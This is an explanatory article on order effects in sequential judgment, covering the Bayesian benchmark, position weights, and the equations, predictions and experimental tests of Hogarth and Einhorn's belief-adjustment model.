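# Order effects in sequential evidence integration and the belief-adjustment model

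## What order effects are and how they are measured

An order effect is a difference in a final judgment that comes only from the order in which the same evidence arrived. Psychologists have studied order effects since the 1920s, initially in persuasion and first impressions of people, and later in estimates of averages and probabilities. Order effects matter wherever someone must reach one conclusion from evidence that comes piece by piece, as do jurors, auditors, physicians, and people who watch a recorded run of an AI agent before labeling it.

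In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) told participants that the spin of a wheel had selected one of two decks of ten cards. In one version, Deck A held six blue cards and four orange ones, and Deck B held the reverse. Participants drew cards from the selected deck, returning each card before the next draw, and after every card they stated how probable each deck was. After two blue cards and one orange card, the correct probability of Deck A is 60%, whatever the order. The average answers were only 0.2 percentage points apart when the orange card came first or second, but the average for Deck A was 9 points lower when it came last. Between a quarter and a third of participants produced this gap. They reacted so strongly to a final orange card that they often put Deck A below 50%, so they favored different decks depending on the order of the same three cards. Forgetting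 is an unlikely explanation, because the screen showed every card drawn so far.

This is a case of recency, an order effect in which later items influence the final judgment more than earlier ones do. In primacy, earlier items have more influence. Sarnoff's participants gave a judgment after every item, which is called step-by-step responding. In end-of-sequence responding, people give a single judgment after seeing all the evidence.

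Psychologists also use "primacy" and "recency" to describe the serial-position effect, the tendency to recall the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. The peak-end rule is a separate finding that people tend to rate a past experience by its most intense and final moments, and that its duration has little effect on the rating.

### Why order should not matter

Bayes' rule supplies the standard against which researchers call an order effect an error. Take two hypotheses, A and B, and express belief as odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Each new item multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the item is under A divided by how probable it is under B. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

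log posterior odds = log prior odds + λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

Here λ₁ is the log-likelihood ratio of the first item, λ₂ that of the second, and so on. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the final belief does not depend on the order of the evidence. The argument assumes that the items are independent given the hypothesis. For the cards, this means that once the deck is known, one draw does not help predict the next. When the items are not independent, their order can itself be informative.

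In Sarnoff's decks, a blue card has a log-likelihood ratio of ln(0.6/0.4), or about +0.405, and an orange card has −0.405. The decks start out equally likely, so the prior log odds are zero. Two blue cards and one orange card add up to +0.405, which converts to odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability of Deck A. The table shows how a perfect Bayesian's belief in Deck A changes with each card in all three orders.

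| Order of the cards | After one card | After two cards | After three cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange, blue, blue | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| blue, orange, blue | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| blue, blue, orange | 60% | 69% | 60% |

A Bayesian's belief may therefore swing along the way without being biased, so only the last column tests for bias. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, adds that grouping does not matter either: a Bayesian who updates after each item ends with the same odds as one who pools all the items and updates once. Step-by-step and end-of-sequence responding should therefore give the same answer.

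The running sum has a second property, distinct from order independence. The current belief contains all the relevant information from past evidence, so a Bayesian could forget the individual items. Sarnoff calls this prior sufficiency and tested it by giving the same participants one-card problems. Each problem started from a probability that matched a belief the participant had earlier reached alone, and used the same card that had come next. The answers should have matched too, but after a blue fourth card they were 6.9 points higher in the sequence than in the one-card problem. Although most participants were order independent, prior sufficiency failed across the whole sample. This is a problem for theories in which people carry forward only their current belief, including the belief-adjustment model and many other theories of order effects.

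The benchmark also assumes that a person starts from a single prior. Someone unsure which prior to hold might start with several and drop those that gave the first piece of evidence a low probability. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proves that this kind of selection can produce primacy, even though the person applies Bayes' rule correctly to each prior they keep.

### Reversed orders and position weights

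The most common way to test for an order effect is to present the same items in one order and then in reverse. In *Number averaging behavior*, Hendrick and Costantini (1970) read sets of six numbers aloud to 17 students, one number every two seconds, and asked for an impression of the average once, at the end of each set. Each set had three high numbers (between 100 and 200) and three low ones (between 5 and 50), with a true mean of 95.8. Students heard every set both high-first and low-first, in a shuffled deck that also contained eight mixed sets, so they would not expect a pattern. The average guess was 101.7 when the high numbers came first and 85.1 when the low numbers did, a primacy effect of 16.6. In a second experiment, the effect was 14.0 when the gap between high and low numbers was wide and 8.2 when it was narrower.

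The reversed-order design is easy to run, and its results are hard to dispute because only the order changes. But it reduces the order effect to one number. Suppose the final judgment is a weighted sum of six items, with position weights w₁ to w₆. Each favorable item scores +1 and each unfavorable item −1. With the favorable items first, the judgment is (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) − (w₄ + w₅ + w₆). Reversing the order flips the sign. The difference between the two judgments is therefore twice the gap between the total weights of the first and second halves, and it contains no information about the weights within each half. With position weights of 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, the measured order effect is zero, even though the first and last items count two and a half times as much as the middle two.

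Benjamin reviewed experiments on probability judgment. Several found that early items outweigh middle ones, and several others found that the latest items outweigh middle ones. Benjamin knew of no experiment designed to identify both effects together, and pointed out that the typical design can show only which of them dominates.

The remedy is to estimate the position weights directly. Researchers present many series in which the value of the item at each position varies independently of the others, and then fit a regression:

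judgment = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + error

Here x₁ is the value of the first item, and so on. If the items are equally informative, flat weights mean no order effect, falling weights mean primacy, rising weights mean recency, and a U shape means that the items at both ends outweigh those in the middle. This method needs many more judgments than a simple reversal. It also needs a value for each item on a common scale. This is one reason Hendrick and Costantini recommended numbers as stimuli, since a number already has a value, while someone has to judge how favorable a word like "stubborn" is. In probability tasks, the log-likelihood ratio can serve as each item's value.

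Position weights also show how small errors in updating can produce order effects. Economists often describe imperfect updating with two exponents, one for how fully people use the new item (c) and one for how fully they use their existing belief (d). The new log odds are c times the log-likelihood ratio of the new item plus d times the old log odds. After three items, the third has a weight of c, the second a weight of cd and the first a weight of cd². A perfect Bayesian has c = d = 1. Benjamin calculated averages of 0.53 for c and 0.88 for d from experiments with sequential evidence. These averages imply weights of roughly 0.41, 0.47 and 0.53 for the first, second and third items, which is a mild recency effect.

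For Sarnoff's cards, these weights would predict a belief in Deck A of about 56% with the orange card first, 55% with it second and 54% with it last. Actual belief was almost the same for the first two positions, then fell 9 points when the orange card came last. That drop nearly disappeared when a fourth card was blue, with people who had seen blue, blue, orange ending up within a point of those who had seen blue, orange, blue. A regression on position would give the last card a heavier weight in data like these, but it would not show that the extra weight went to a last card that contradicted the earlier ones, because position weights only describe how much an item counts on average.

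### From Lund to Anderson

The first experiments on order effects used arguments. In 1925 Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students a document supporting one side of a controversial issue, followed by a document supporting the other. Whichever side came first had more influence, and Lund proposed a law of primacy in persuasion. The law held up until 1950, when Cromwell reported that later arguments were more effective.

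The most famous demonstration of primacy comes from Solomon Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). Asch read six traits to a group of 34 people: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. A second group of 24 heard the list in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described someone whose serious difficulties got in the way of their abilities. Asch thought that the first words set up a "direction" and that people interpreted later words to fit it, so that "impulsive" meant something better after "intelligent" than after "envious". He explicitly distinguished this from the primacy known from memory research, arguing that the effect depended more on how the content of the early items bore on the later ones than on their position.

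Asch's data were less uniform than textbook accounts of them. When another 24 people heard both orders, 14 said their impression changed and 10 said it did not, some of them because they had waited for the whole list before forming an impression. In another experiment, the list ended with a single dubious trait, "evasive". Some listeners gave it little weight, while others said it overturned everything they had thought.

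Modern replications support a weaker effect. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, found a small advantage for descriptions like "fun, witty, and vicious" over the same words reversed, but no evidence that listeners simply assume a speaker puts the most important thing first. The replication atlas of FORRT, a network for open and reproducible research, lists three replications under *Forming impressions of personality*, two with mixed results and one failure. The failed replication tested a different claim of Asch's, that warmth is especially important, so it does not count against the trait-order result. A more serious limit is that primacy in lists of words does not guarantee primacy when people judge actual behavior. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reports a series of preregistered analyses of such judgments, in which those from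 later situations were more closely tied to the overall impression than those from early ones.

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in 1959 that timing could reverse the effect. They edited the transcripts of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer (also described in LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*) so that each side's material formed a single block. Then they varied two delays. The first side had the advantage when the blocks came back to back and people gave their opinion a week later. The second side had the advantage when a week separated the blocks and people gave their opinion right after the second. Miller and Campbell also measured what people retained, and retention did not account for the changes of opinion, although forgetting would be a natural explanation. Memory fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards, so a fresh block has a large advantage over a week-old one,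 and that advantage shrinks once both are old.

Norman Anderson, who worked on the problem through the 1960s, put these effects into a single equation. In Anderson's averaging model the judgment is a weighted average of the item values (s₁ to sₙ) and an initial impression (s₀) that the person holds before any evidence arrives:

judgment = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Because the model averages traits instead of adding them, a mildly favorable trait can lower the judgment of a person whose other traits are highly favorable. Order affects the judgment only through the weights. Anderson explained primacy by declining attention. He proposed that people listen less closely as the list goes on, so later items get smaller weights. Asch held instead that earlier items change the meaning of later ones. Hendrick and Costantini summarize evidence that favors Anderson's explanation.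 When experimenters made people recall the words or pronounce each one aloud, which keeps attention up, recency replaced primacy. If early words changed the meaning of later ones, it is hard to see why saying the later words aloud would undo that change.

The same average can also be built up one item at a time, with each new item moving the judgment a fraction of the way from its current value toward the item's value. For all items to count equally, the fraction has to shrink as evidence accumulates, because each new item is a smaller share of the total. Failing to shrink it enough can produce a recency effect, in which later items count more. For example, someone who always moves halfway gives the last of three items a weight of one half, the second a quarter and the first an eighth.

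The averaging model can fit primacy, recency or a flat profile, but the equation alone does not predict which of them a given task will produce. Findings were already mixed when Carl Hovland and colleagues at Yale published *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* in 1957. The encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* describes some studies that found primacy, some that found recency and some that found neither. The response format may explain some of this variation. When Anderson asked for a running guess after every number, in a task much like Hendrick and Costantini's, he found strong recency instead of primacy. But Miller and Campbell obtained both effects by changing only the delays, so the response format cannot fully explain the direction. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model to predict the direction from the features of the task.

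## The equations and predictions of the belief-adjustment model

In the belief-adjustment model, a person starts from their current belief, the anchor, and adjusts it up or down in response to each new piece of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn developed the idea for several years before publishing the full model in 1992, and other researchers were already using earlier versions. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues cite a 1987 version in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) draws on one from 1989.

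The direction of an order effect depends on how people code each item, whether they adjust their belief after every item or only once, and whether their sensitivity to evidence changes over the sequence.

### The step-by-step rule

For step-by-step responding, the model has a single updating rule, which White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, restate along with the rest of the model:

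Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the belief after k items, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The anchor is Sₖ₋₁, the belief before the latest item, and S₀ is the belief before any evidence. The latest item is xₖ, and s(xₖ) is the person's own evaluation of it. R is the reference point the person compares that evaluation with. The adjustment weight wₖ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the difference between s(xₖ) and R that is added to the anchor.

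The reference point depends on how people code the evidence. In evaluation mode, they code each item as for or against a hypothesis, whatever they currently believe. A juror does this when asking whether an alibi counts for or against guilt. R is then 0, and s(xₖ) runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The rule becomes a form of adding:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖs(xₖ)

In estimation mode, people code each item as above or below their current belief, as they would when estimating an average. R is then Sₖ₋₁, s(xₖ) runs from 0 to 1, and the rule becomes a form of averaging:

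Sₖ = (1 − wₖ)Sₖ₋₁ + wₖs(xₖ)

The same item can move a belief in opposite directions in the two modes. In estimation mode, an item with a value of 0.6 raises a belief of 0.5 but lowers a belief of 0.7. In evaluation mode, a favorable item never lowers the belief.

In both modes, the evaluation of an item does not depend on the items before it. The model therefore leaves out Asch's explanation of primacy, in which earlier items change the meaning of later ones.

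### The contrast effect

Hogarth and Einhorn did not treat the adjustment weight as a constant. They made it depend on the current belief:

wₖ = αSₖ₋₁ when s(xₖ) ≤ R

wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) when s(xₖ) > R

The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. These weights produce a contrast effect, meaning that the stronger the current belief, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata, in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, also call this a surprise effect.

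Suppose someone in evaluation mode has α = 1 and receives a negative item with s(xₖ) = −0.4. The item removes 40% of whatever belief the person has. The table compares this person with a Bayesian for whom the same item would lower a belief of 0.5 to 0.3.

| Belief before the item | Belief after it in the model | Belief after it under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
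| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The main difference is in the first row. A Bayesian who has reached 0.9 has usually seen a lot of favorable evidence, and one contrary item cancels only part of it. In the model, a contrary item lowers a strong belief more than a weak one because the strong belief is further from the bottom of the scale.

### Order effects in evaluation mode

In evaluation mode, the step-by-step rule produces order effects only through the contrast effect. If the weight were constant, the final belief would be the starting belief plus a fixed multiple of the sum of the items, whatever their order.

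If an item's strength is the size of its evaluation multiplied by the person's sensitivity to it, a positive item has strength p = βs(xₖ) and a negative item has strength n = α|s(xₖ)|. A positive item removes a fraction p of the person's remaining doubt, 1 − S, and a negative item removes a fraction n of the person's belief, S.

If all the items are positive, the doubt shrinks by one factor after another:

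1 − Sₖ = (1 − S₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

A product does not depend on the order of its factors, so there is no order effect. The same reasoning applies to S when all the items are negative. Now take one positive and one negative item:

Positive first: [S₀ + p(1 − S₀)](1 − n) = S₀(1 − p)(1 − n) + p − pn

Negative first: S₀(1 − n) + p[1 − S₀(1 − n)] = S₀(1 − p)(1 − n) + p

The final belief is higher by pn when the positive item comes last than when it comes first. The size of this recency effect does not depend on the starting belief. For example, suppose the starting belief is 0.5 and p = n = 0.4. If the positive item comes first, it raises the belief to 0.7, and the negative item then lowers it by 40% to 0.42. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58. The difference is 0.16, which equals pn.

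Because the effect is a product of strengths, stronger conflicts should produce more recency. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports larger recency effects when the conflicting items were farther apart in value. Longer blocks should also produce more recency. With items of strength 0.4, belief ends at 0.30 after two positive items followed by two negative ones, and at 0.70 after the reverse order. The gap is narrower if the items alternate, with a final belief of 0.39 when the series starts with a positive item and 0.61 when it starts with a negative one.

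The equations also give precise predictions for Sarnoff's card experiment, in which people saw two blue cards and one orange card. If a blue card raises someone's belief in Deck A from 50% to 60%, its strength, p, is 0.2. If the orange card's strength, n, is also 0.2, the model predicts a final belief of 62% with the orange card first, 58% with it second and 54% with it last. Moving the orange card from first to second lowers belief after two cards by pn, but the last blue card then multiplies this gap by 1 − p. Moving it from second to last lowers the final belief by the full pn because no card follows.

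Sarnoff's averages do not fit this pattern, because they barely differed between the first two positions and then dropped by 9 points. To match them, p would have to be close to 1, which would mean that a single blue card made people almost certain of Deck A. The model also predicts that a fourth, blue card would remove only a fifth of the gap, but the gap in fact nearly vanished. The model gets the direction right, but participants reacted more sharply to a contrary last card, and recovered from it more fully, than the model predicts.

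### Order effects in estimation mode

Estimation mode can produce recency even when every item is favorable. For example, with α and β equal to 1 and an initial belief of 0.5, two items worth 0.9 and 0.6 lead to a final belief of 0.63 in that order and about 0.71 in the reverse order.

With the 0.9 item first, the weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the belief rises by half of the 0.4 difference, to 0.7. The 0.6 item is now below the belief, so it counts as negative. Its weight is 0.7, and the belief falls by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, to 0.63.

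With the 0.6 item first, the belief rises only to 0.55. The 0.9 item then has a weight of 0.45 and raises the belief by 0.45 × 0.35, to about 0.71. The final belief is higher when the better item comes last.

This recency would occur even without the contrast effect. With a constant weight w, the order effect is w² times the difference between the two items. A weight of 0.5 and a difference of 0.3 give 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, close to the 0.078 in the example. The recency arises because the adjustments do not shrink enough from one item to the next, which can also produce recency in Anderson's averaging model.

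The coding mode therefore changes a central prediction. If someone codes the same two items as support for a hypothesis, both are positive and their order should not matter. To test the claim that consistent evidence produces no order effect, an experimenter needs some reason to think that participants are evaluating rather than estimating. White and colleagues use the type of task and the response scale as guides to the mode. They associate estimation with scales that run from zero upward and evaluation with scales with negative and positive sides. They add that some researchers instead choose whichever version of the model fits their data better.

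### Judging once at the end

End-of-sequence responding gives people the option of holding back until they have all the evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn described this as a single adjustment, and White and colleagues give two versions of the equation:

Sₖ = S₀ + wₖ[s(x₁, …, xₖ) − R]

Sₖ = s(x₁) + wₖ[s(x₂, …, xₖ) − R]

In the first version, the anchor is the person's belief before seeing any evidence, and s(x₁, …, xₖ) is a single combined evaluation of all the evidence. In the second, the anchor comes from the first item, and the combined evaluation covers only the later items. Hogarth and Einhorn did not specify how the items are combined, but suggested that it might be by a weighted average.

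The choice between the two versions matters a great deal. If the combined evaluation is a plain average, the first version produces no order effect at all, because an average does not depend on order. The second version can produce primacy because the first item has a special role. In estimation mode, with R equal to the anchor, it becomes:

Sₖ = (1 − wₖ)s(x₁) + wₖ × (average of the later items)

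The first item has a weight of 1 − wₖ, and the others share wₖ equally. With six items and wₖ = 0.5, the first counts for 0.5 and each of the other five for 0.1. All six would count equally if wₖ were 5/6, and the first has extra influence whenever wₖ is smaller than that.

Primacy therefore results from adjusting too little, which the equation does not guarantee. The earlier items worth 0.9 and 0.6 show this in the second version if we carry over the weights from the step-by-step rule, as White and colleagues do for the first version. When α and β are both 0.5, the final belief is 0.77 with the better item first and 0.66 with it last, which is primacy. When both are 1, the final beliefs are 0.63 and 0.72, which is recency.

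The two rules could explain why Hendrick and Costantini found primacy when people averaged numbers, while Anderson found recency. In the model, people who guess once at the end can anchor on the first number and adjust once, while people who keep a running guess adjust repeatedly.

For complex tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to update step by step even when they have to answer only once. A task is complex when each item contains a lot of information or the material is unfamiliar, as in a legal case. Qiao and Lagnado explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that revising a single opinion as the evidence comes in takes less memory and effort than holding many complicated items in mind and combining them at the end. The final answer is then the last of a series of private adjustments, so it should show the same recency as answers given aloud at each step.

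### Why long series can produce primacy

With constant sensitivity, longer blocks of mixed evidence make recency stronger, as in the evaluation-mode examples. To explain primacy in long series, Hogarth and Einhorn also assumed that people become less sensitive to new evidence as they accumulate more of it. In the equations, α and β fall over the series, so a late item has less strength than it would have had earlier.

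How far must sensitivity fall before recency turns into primacy? Return to the example with a starting belief of 0.5 and two opposing items of strength 0.4, but let whichever item comes second have a lower strength, q:

Positive first: 0.7(1 − q)

Negative first: 0.3 + 0.7q

The two are equal when q = 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. Recency persists above that value, though it is weaker, and below it the first item has more influence. In general, if the first item has strength a, the order effect reverses at q = a/(1 + a), whatever the starting belief. Recency is easier to reverse when the evidence is weak. It reverses if an item of strength 0.1 loses more than about 9% of its strength in second place, compared with 29% for an item of strength 0.4.

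Applying the formula repeatedly gives the rate of decline at which every item in a longer series counts equally. Starting from 0.4, the strengths are 1/2.5, 1/3.5, 1/4.5, 1/5.5 and so on, or about 0.40, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.18. These are the same kind of shrinking fractions used in a running average. People show recency if their sensitivity falls more slowly than this and primacy if it falls faster.

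A steady percentage decline in item strength can produce both. The next table shows the final beliefs of someone who starts at 0.5 and sees a block of positive items and an equally long block of negative ones. In the middle columns, every item has a strength of 0.4. In the last two, the first item has a strength of 0.4 and each later one is 20% weaker than the one before. The 20% is an illustration, since the model does not specify a rate.

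| Total number of items | Constant strength, positive first | Constant strength, negative first | Declining strength, positive first | Declining strength, negative first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

When strength declines, there is slight recency after two or four items, slight primacy after eight and strong primacy after twenty. The first items move the belief a long way, and the late ones are too weak to move it back.

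This result depends on sensitivity continuing to decline. If sensitivity dropped and then leveled off above zero, the most recent items would dominate a long enough series, because each new item would again remove a fixed fraction of the belief or doubt. Tiredness or fading attention could cause a continuing decline, but the equations do not specify a cause.

### The predictions and what they rest on

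Hogarth and Einhorn combined these ideas into predictions for different kinds of task. They counted series of 2 to 12 items as short and series of 17 or more as long.

| Series | Task | Judgment after every item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Simple or complex | Push toward primacy | Push toward primacy |

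In evaluation mode, the recency predictions apply only to mixed evidence. The entries for long series describe a tendency because declining sensitivity may not overcome the recency that repeated adjustment produces. Hogarth and Einhorn also reported five experiments in the 1992 paper and, as Qiao and Lagnado note, observed recency in complex tasks in both response modes.

Only some of the predictions in the table follow from the equations. Given the contrast weights and constant sensitivity, step-by-step evaluation must produce recency when one item is positive and the other negative, and no order effect when all items have the same sign. These are the model's most testable claims. *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996) confirmed the first in a simulated radar task with two conflicting clues. Recency in step-by-step estimation also follows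 from the equations when two items lie on the same side of the starting belief, as in the example above.

The other predictions need further assumptions. The model predicts primacy in short, simple tasks only if people anchor on the first item and then adjust too little. It predicts recency in complex tasks with a single final judgment only if people switch to step-by-step processing without being asked. Qiao and Lagnado found no recency when people made a single final judgment of a criminal case, but they did find it when people responded step by step. The model predicts primacy in long series only if sensitivity falls fast enough, and the equations do not specify a boundary at 12 or 17 items.

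These assumptions make the model flexible enough to fit conflicting results. For example, *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* considers the model as an explanation for decisions about how far to inflate a balloon. Participants could have been evaluating or estimating, and they could have adjusted after every pump, used an overall impression or switched between the two. When an experiment does not establish which processes people used, almost any order effect is compatible with some version of the model. White and colleagues fitted the model to opinion surveys and concluded that its parameters need tighter restrictions.

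The model also has no variable for how long ago a person saw each item, only for how many items they have seen, so it cannot explain why changing only the delays reversed the order effect in Miller and Campbell's experiment. Their task was complex and short, with one judgment at the end, so the table predicts recency whatever the delays.

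## Experiments on judging at each step and judging at the end

For short, simple series, the belief-adjustment model predicts recency when people respond after every item and primacy when they respond once at the end. Some of the evidence is older than the model. In 1965 Stewart asked people to evaluate a person after every trait word, and found recency. Hendrick and Costantini contrast this with the experiments in which people evaluated the person once, after the last word, which had always found primacy. Experiments with numbers showed the same pattern. Anderson found recency when people gave running guesses, and Hendrick and Costantini found primacy when people guessed at the end.

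Two experiments with trait words show how strongly the latest item can influence judgments. In *Sequential effects in impression formation with binary intermittent responding* (1969), 100 undergraduates saw three favorable and three unfavorable adjectives in all 20 possible orders. After each adjective they said whether they liked or disliked the person, and their answers showed recency. *Differential influence of information in an impression-formation task with binary intermittent responding* (1970), a follow-up with 64 and then 40 undergraduates, used sets of three adjectives. In most sets, the current adjective appeared to influence the response more than the earlier ones did. Some participants may have thought the repeated question was about the newest word. If so, their answers would overstate how much their overall impression had changed.

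A better test varies only the response mode. In *Content and Order in the Formation of Impressions*, Mink and Briggs (1965) took two contrasting descriptions of a character from each of three short stories and varied the order in which people read them. Everyone rated the character after the second description, and some also gave a rating after the first. First impressions dominated when people rated only at the end, but last impressions gained influence when people also gave the earlier rating. This pattern held only when neither description was much more powerful than the other. For two of the three characters, one description shaped the final impression whatever the order, so the clearest evidence for a reversal comes from just one character.

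For complex material, the model predicts recency whether people judge at each step or only at the end. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) tested this with summaries of six real criminal cases from Polish courts. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. Forty people with no legal background and 80 legal professionals rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both parts. In three of the six cases, they also gave a rating after the first part. The final ratings showed recency, and the extra rating made it stronger. If the conditions were balanced, the test statistics imply that the recency effect with one rating was roughly two-fifths as large as with two.

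This fits the model better than Qiao and Lagnado's findings from a criminal case, since they found recency only when people responded step by step. Wojciechowski and colleagues' participants read the cases at home, so nobody could check that they followed the intended order, but both results also appeared in the first phase of a laboratory follow-up.

### Evidence that points the same way

In evaluation mode, the model predicts recency for conflicting evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues confirmed the first prediction but not the second. They found that the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart two items were in value, whether or not the items were consistent.

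This is hard to reconcile with evaluation mode, but the model predicts it for estimation mode, where the order effect grows with the difference between two items even when both are favorable.

One can defend the model by supposing that participants were estimating, even though Tubbs and colleagues had designed the tasks for evaluation. But this makes the prediction about consistent evidence much harder to test.

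The same experiments rule out misunderstanding of the task as an explanation for recency. Tubbs and colleagues trained some participants to understand the task and assess the evidence, and recency persisted. Practice does not seem to remove it either. In the three experiments in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people classified a series of planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, the plane's route and its identification, and received feedback after stating their belief. Order effects remained, and the results generally matched Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions.

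### When a weak case backfires

In four experiments reported in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) presented people with both sides of a dispute. A case that people judged on its own to be weak support for one side often increased confidence in the opposing side when it came second. This was more likely when the first case was stronger. The result conflicts with the model's assumption that evidence for one side never strengthens belief in the other.

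Suppose the prosecution speaks first, and let S be the belief in guilt after its case. The defense then presents a case with strength d, between 0 and 1. In evaluation mode with full sensitivity, the belief becomes S(1 − d). Any d above zero lowers this belief, so even the weakest defense must help the defendant a little.

Estimation mode has the same problem. If the defense case alone would leave people thinking that guilt is less likely than innocence, its value on the guilt scale is below 0.5, so it must lower any belief above 0.5. The model also predicts a larger drop after a stronger prosecution case, because the belief is further from the value of the defense case. But McKenzie and colleagues found that a strong first case made a weak reply more likely to backfire.

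Their explanation is that people compare a case with a demanding reference point. People expect each side to present its best points and leave out its worst, so a case that is still weak falls short of what they expected. Adding a reference point, r, to the belief-adjustment rule shows how this could work. If d is greater than r, the belief in guilt falls to S[1 − (d − r)]. If d is less than r, it rises to S + (1 − S)(r − d).

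The reference point can also move, so a strong prosecution may lead people to expect more from the defense. The table applies both rules to the same weak defense case, with a strength of 0.2. The values of r are invented for illustration.

| Prosecution case | Belief in guilt before the defense | Reference point r | Belief after the defense, evaluation mode | Belief after the defense, stricter reference point |
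|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

When McKenzie and colleagues made it clear that a weak case was unbiased, the case moved confidence in the intended direction. This supports the idea that people were inferring something from the advocate's failure to present anything better. That inference can be reasonable, so a case that backfires is not necessarily a sign of bias.

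The order of the two cases had a small effect on the final judgment. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, the average probability of guilt in McKenzie's study was 0.72 when a strong prosecution came before a weak defense and 0.75 in the reverse order, a recency effect of 3 percentage points. Comparing final judgments between the two orders would not reveal the backfiring, which is a change in belief from before the second case to after it.

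### Most people may show no order effect

Average order effects can give the impression that everyone shares the same mild bias. Sarnoff's card experiment suggests otherwise.

Sarnoff recruited 60 people online for each of four versions of the task. In the two main versions, the decks were equally likely at first, and the majority color made up 60% of each deck in one version and 80% in the other. Sarnoff excluded people who made basic mistakes, such as updating in the wrong direction, in at least half of their decisions, which left 47 and 48 people in these two versions. They drew four cards in each round, and the same person saw a single contrary card second, third or last in different rounds.

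Sarnoff clustered participants by their answers, without assuming any particular updating rule, to look for different types of people. One group contained 14 of the 47 people (30%) in the version with 60% decks and 11 of the 48 (23%) in the version with 80% decks. With 60% decks, this group's belief in the favored deck was 38.1 percentage points lower when the contrary card came last than when it came second or third. The other 33 people showed no order effect in these sequences.

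Across the whole sample, the order effect after four cards averaged about 10 points, but almost nobody had a bias of that size. The average is close to what a 38-point effect in 30% of people and no effect in the rest would produce. The average belief after four cards was also close to correct, at 68.7% compared with a Bayesian answer of 69%, even though a minority of people made large errors.

The tendency was fairly stable within the session. People with a large order effect after three cards usually had one after four, with a correlation of 0.715. Nobody has shown from these data that the tendency lasts for weeks or applies to other kinds of evidence. Because of the exclusions, the percentages describe people who made relatively few basic mistakes.

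Sarnoff reports that Kieren and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when different people saw different sequences. Their participants overreacted to a signal that broke a streak, then roughly returned to their initial belief after the next signal.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people received AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of the ten trials per task, participants learned whether the AI had been correct and reported how likely they thought it was to be correct in future. In 67.3% of trials, the reported belief did not change.

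Across all the trials that Biswas and colleagues could compare with a Bayesian benchmark, reports moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494). Among the reports that changed, the slope was 0.949. The overall slope therefore combined many reports that did not change with a smaller number that moved almost as far as the benchmark. People were more likely to change their report when the outcome differed more from their previous belief.

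The experiment shows a difficulty with the step-by-step equations, in which any item that differs from the reference point changes the belief at least slightly. However, people who reported no change may have rounded away a small one, and Biswas and colleagues could not distinguish this from a belief that had stayed the same. The experiment does not measure order effects, because it did not compare different orders of the same outcomes.

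### Beliefs formed in sequence are more extreme

A Bayesian can keep only the current belief and forget the individual items. This property, called prior sufficiency, failed even among people who showed no order effect. In the version with 60% decks, the 33 people without order effects held higher beliefs after four cards than in the matching one-card problems. The gap was 4.2 points when the contrary card came second, 10 points when it came third and 13.1 points when it came last. The pattern was the same with 80% decks.

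When the last card was contrary, the order-dependent group's beliefs were 19.4 points lower than in a one-card problem with the same starting belief. When the contrary card came third and a favorable card followed, their beliefs were 13.4 points higher than in the one-card problem. The overreaction to the contrary card and the recovery after the favorable one therefore both depended on having seen the earlier cards, and the model's contrast effect cannot explain this dependence.

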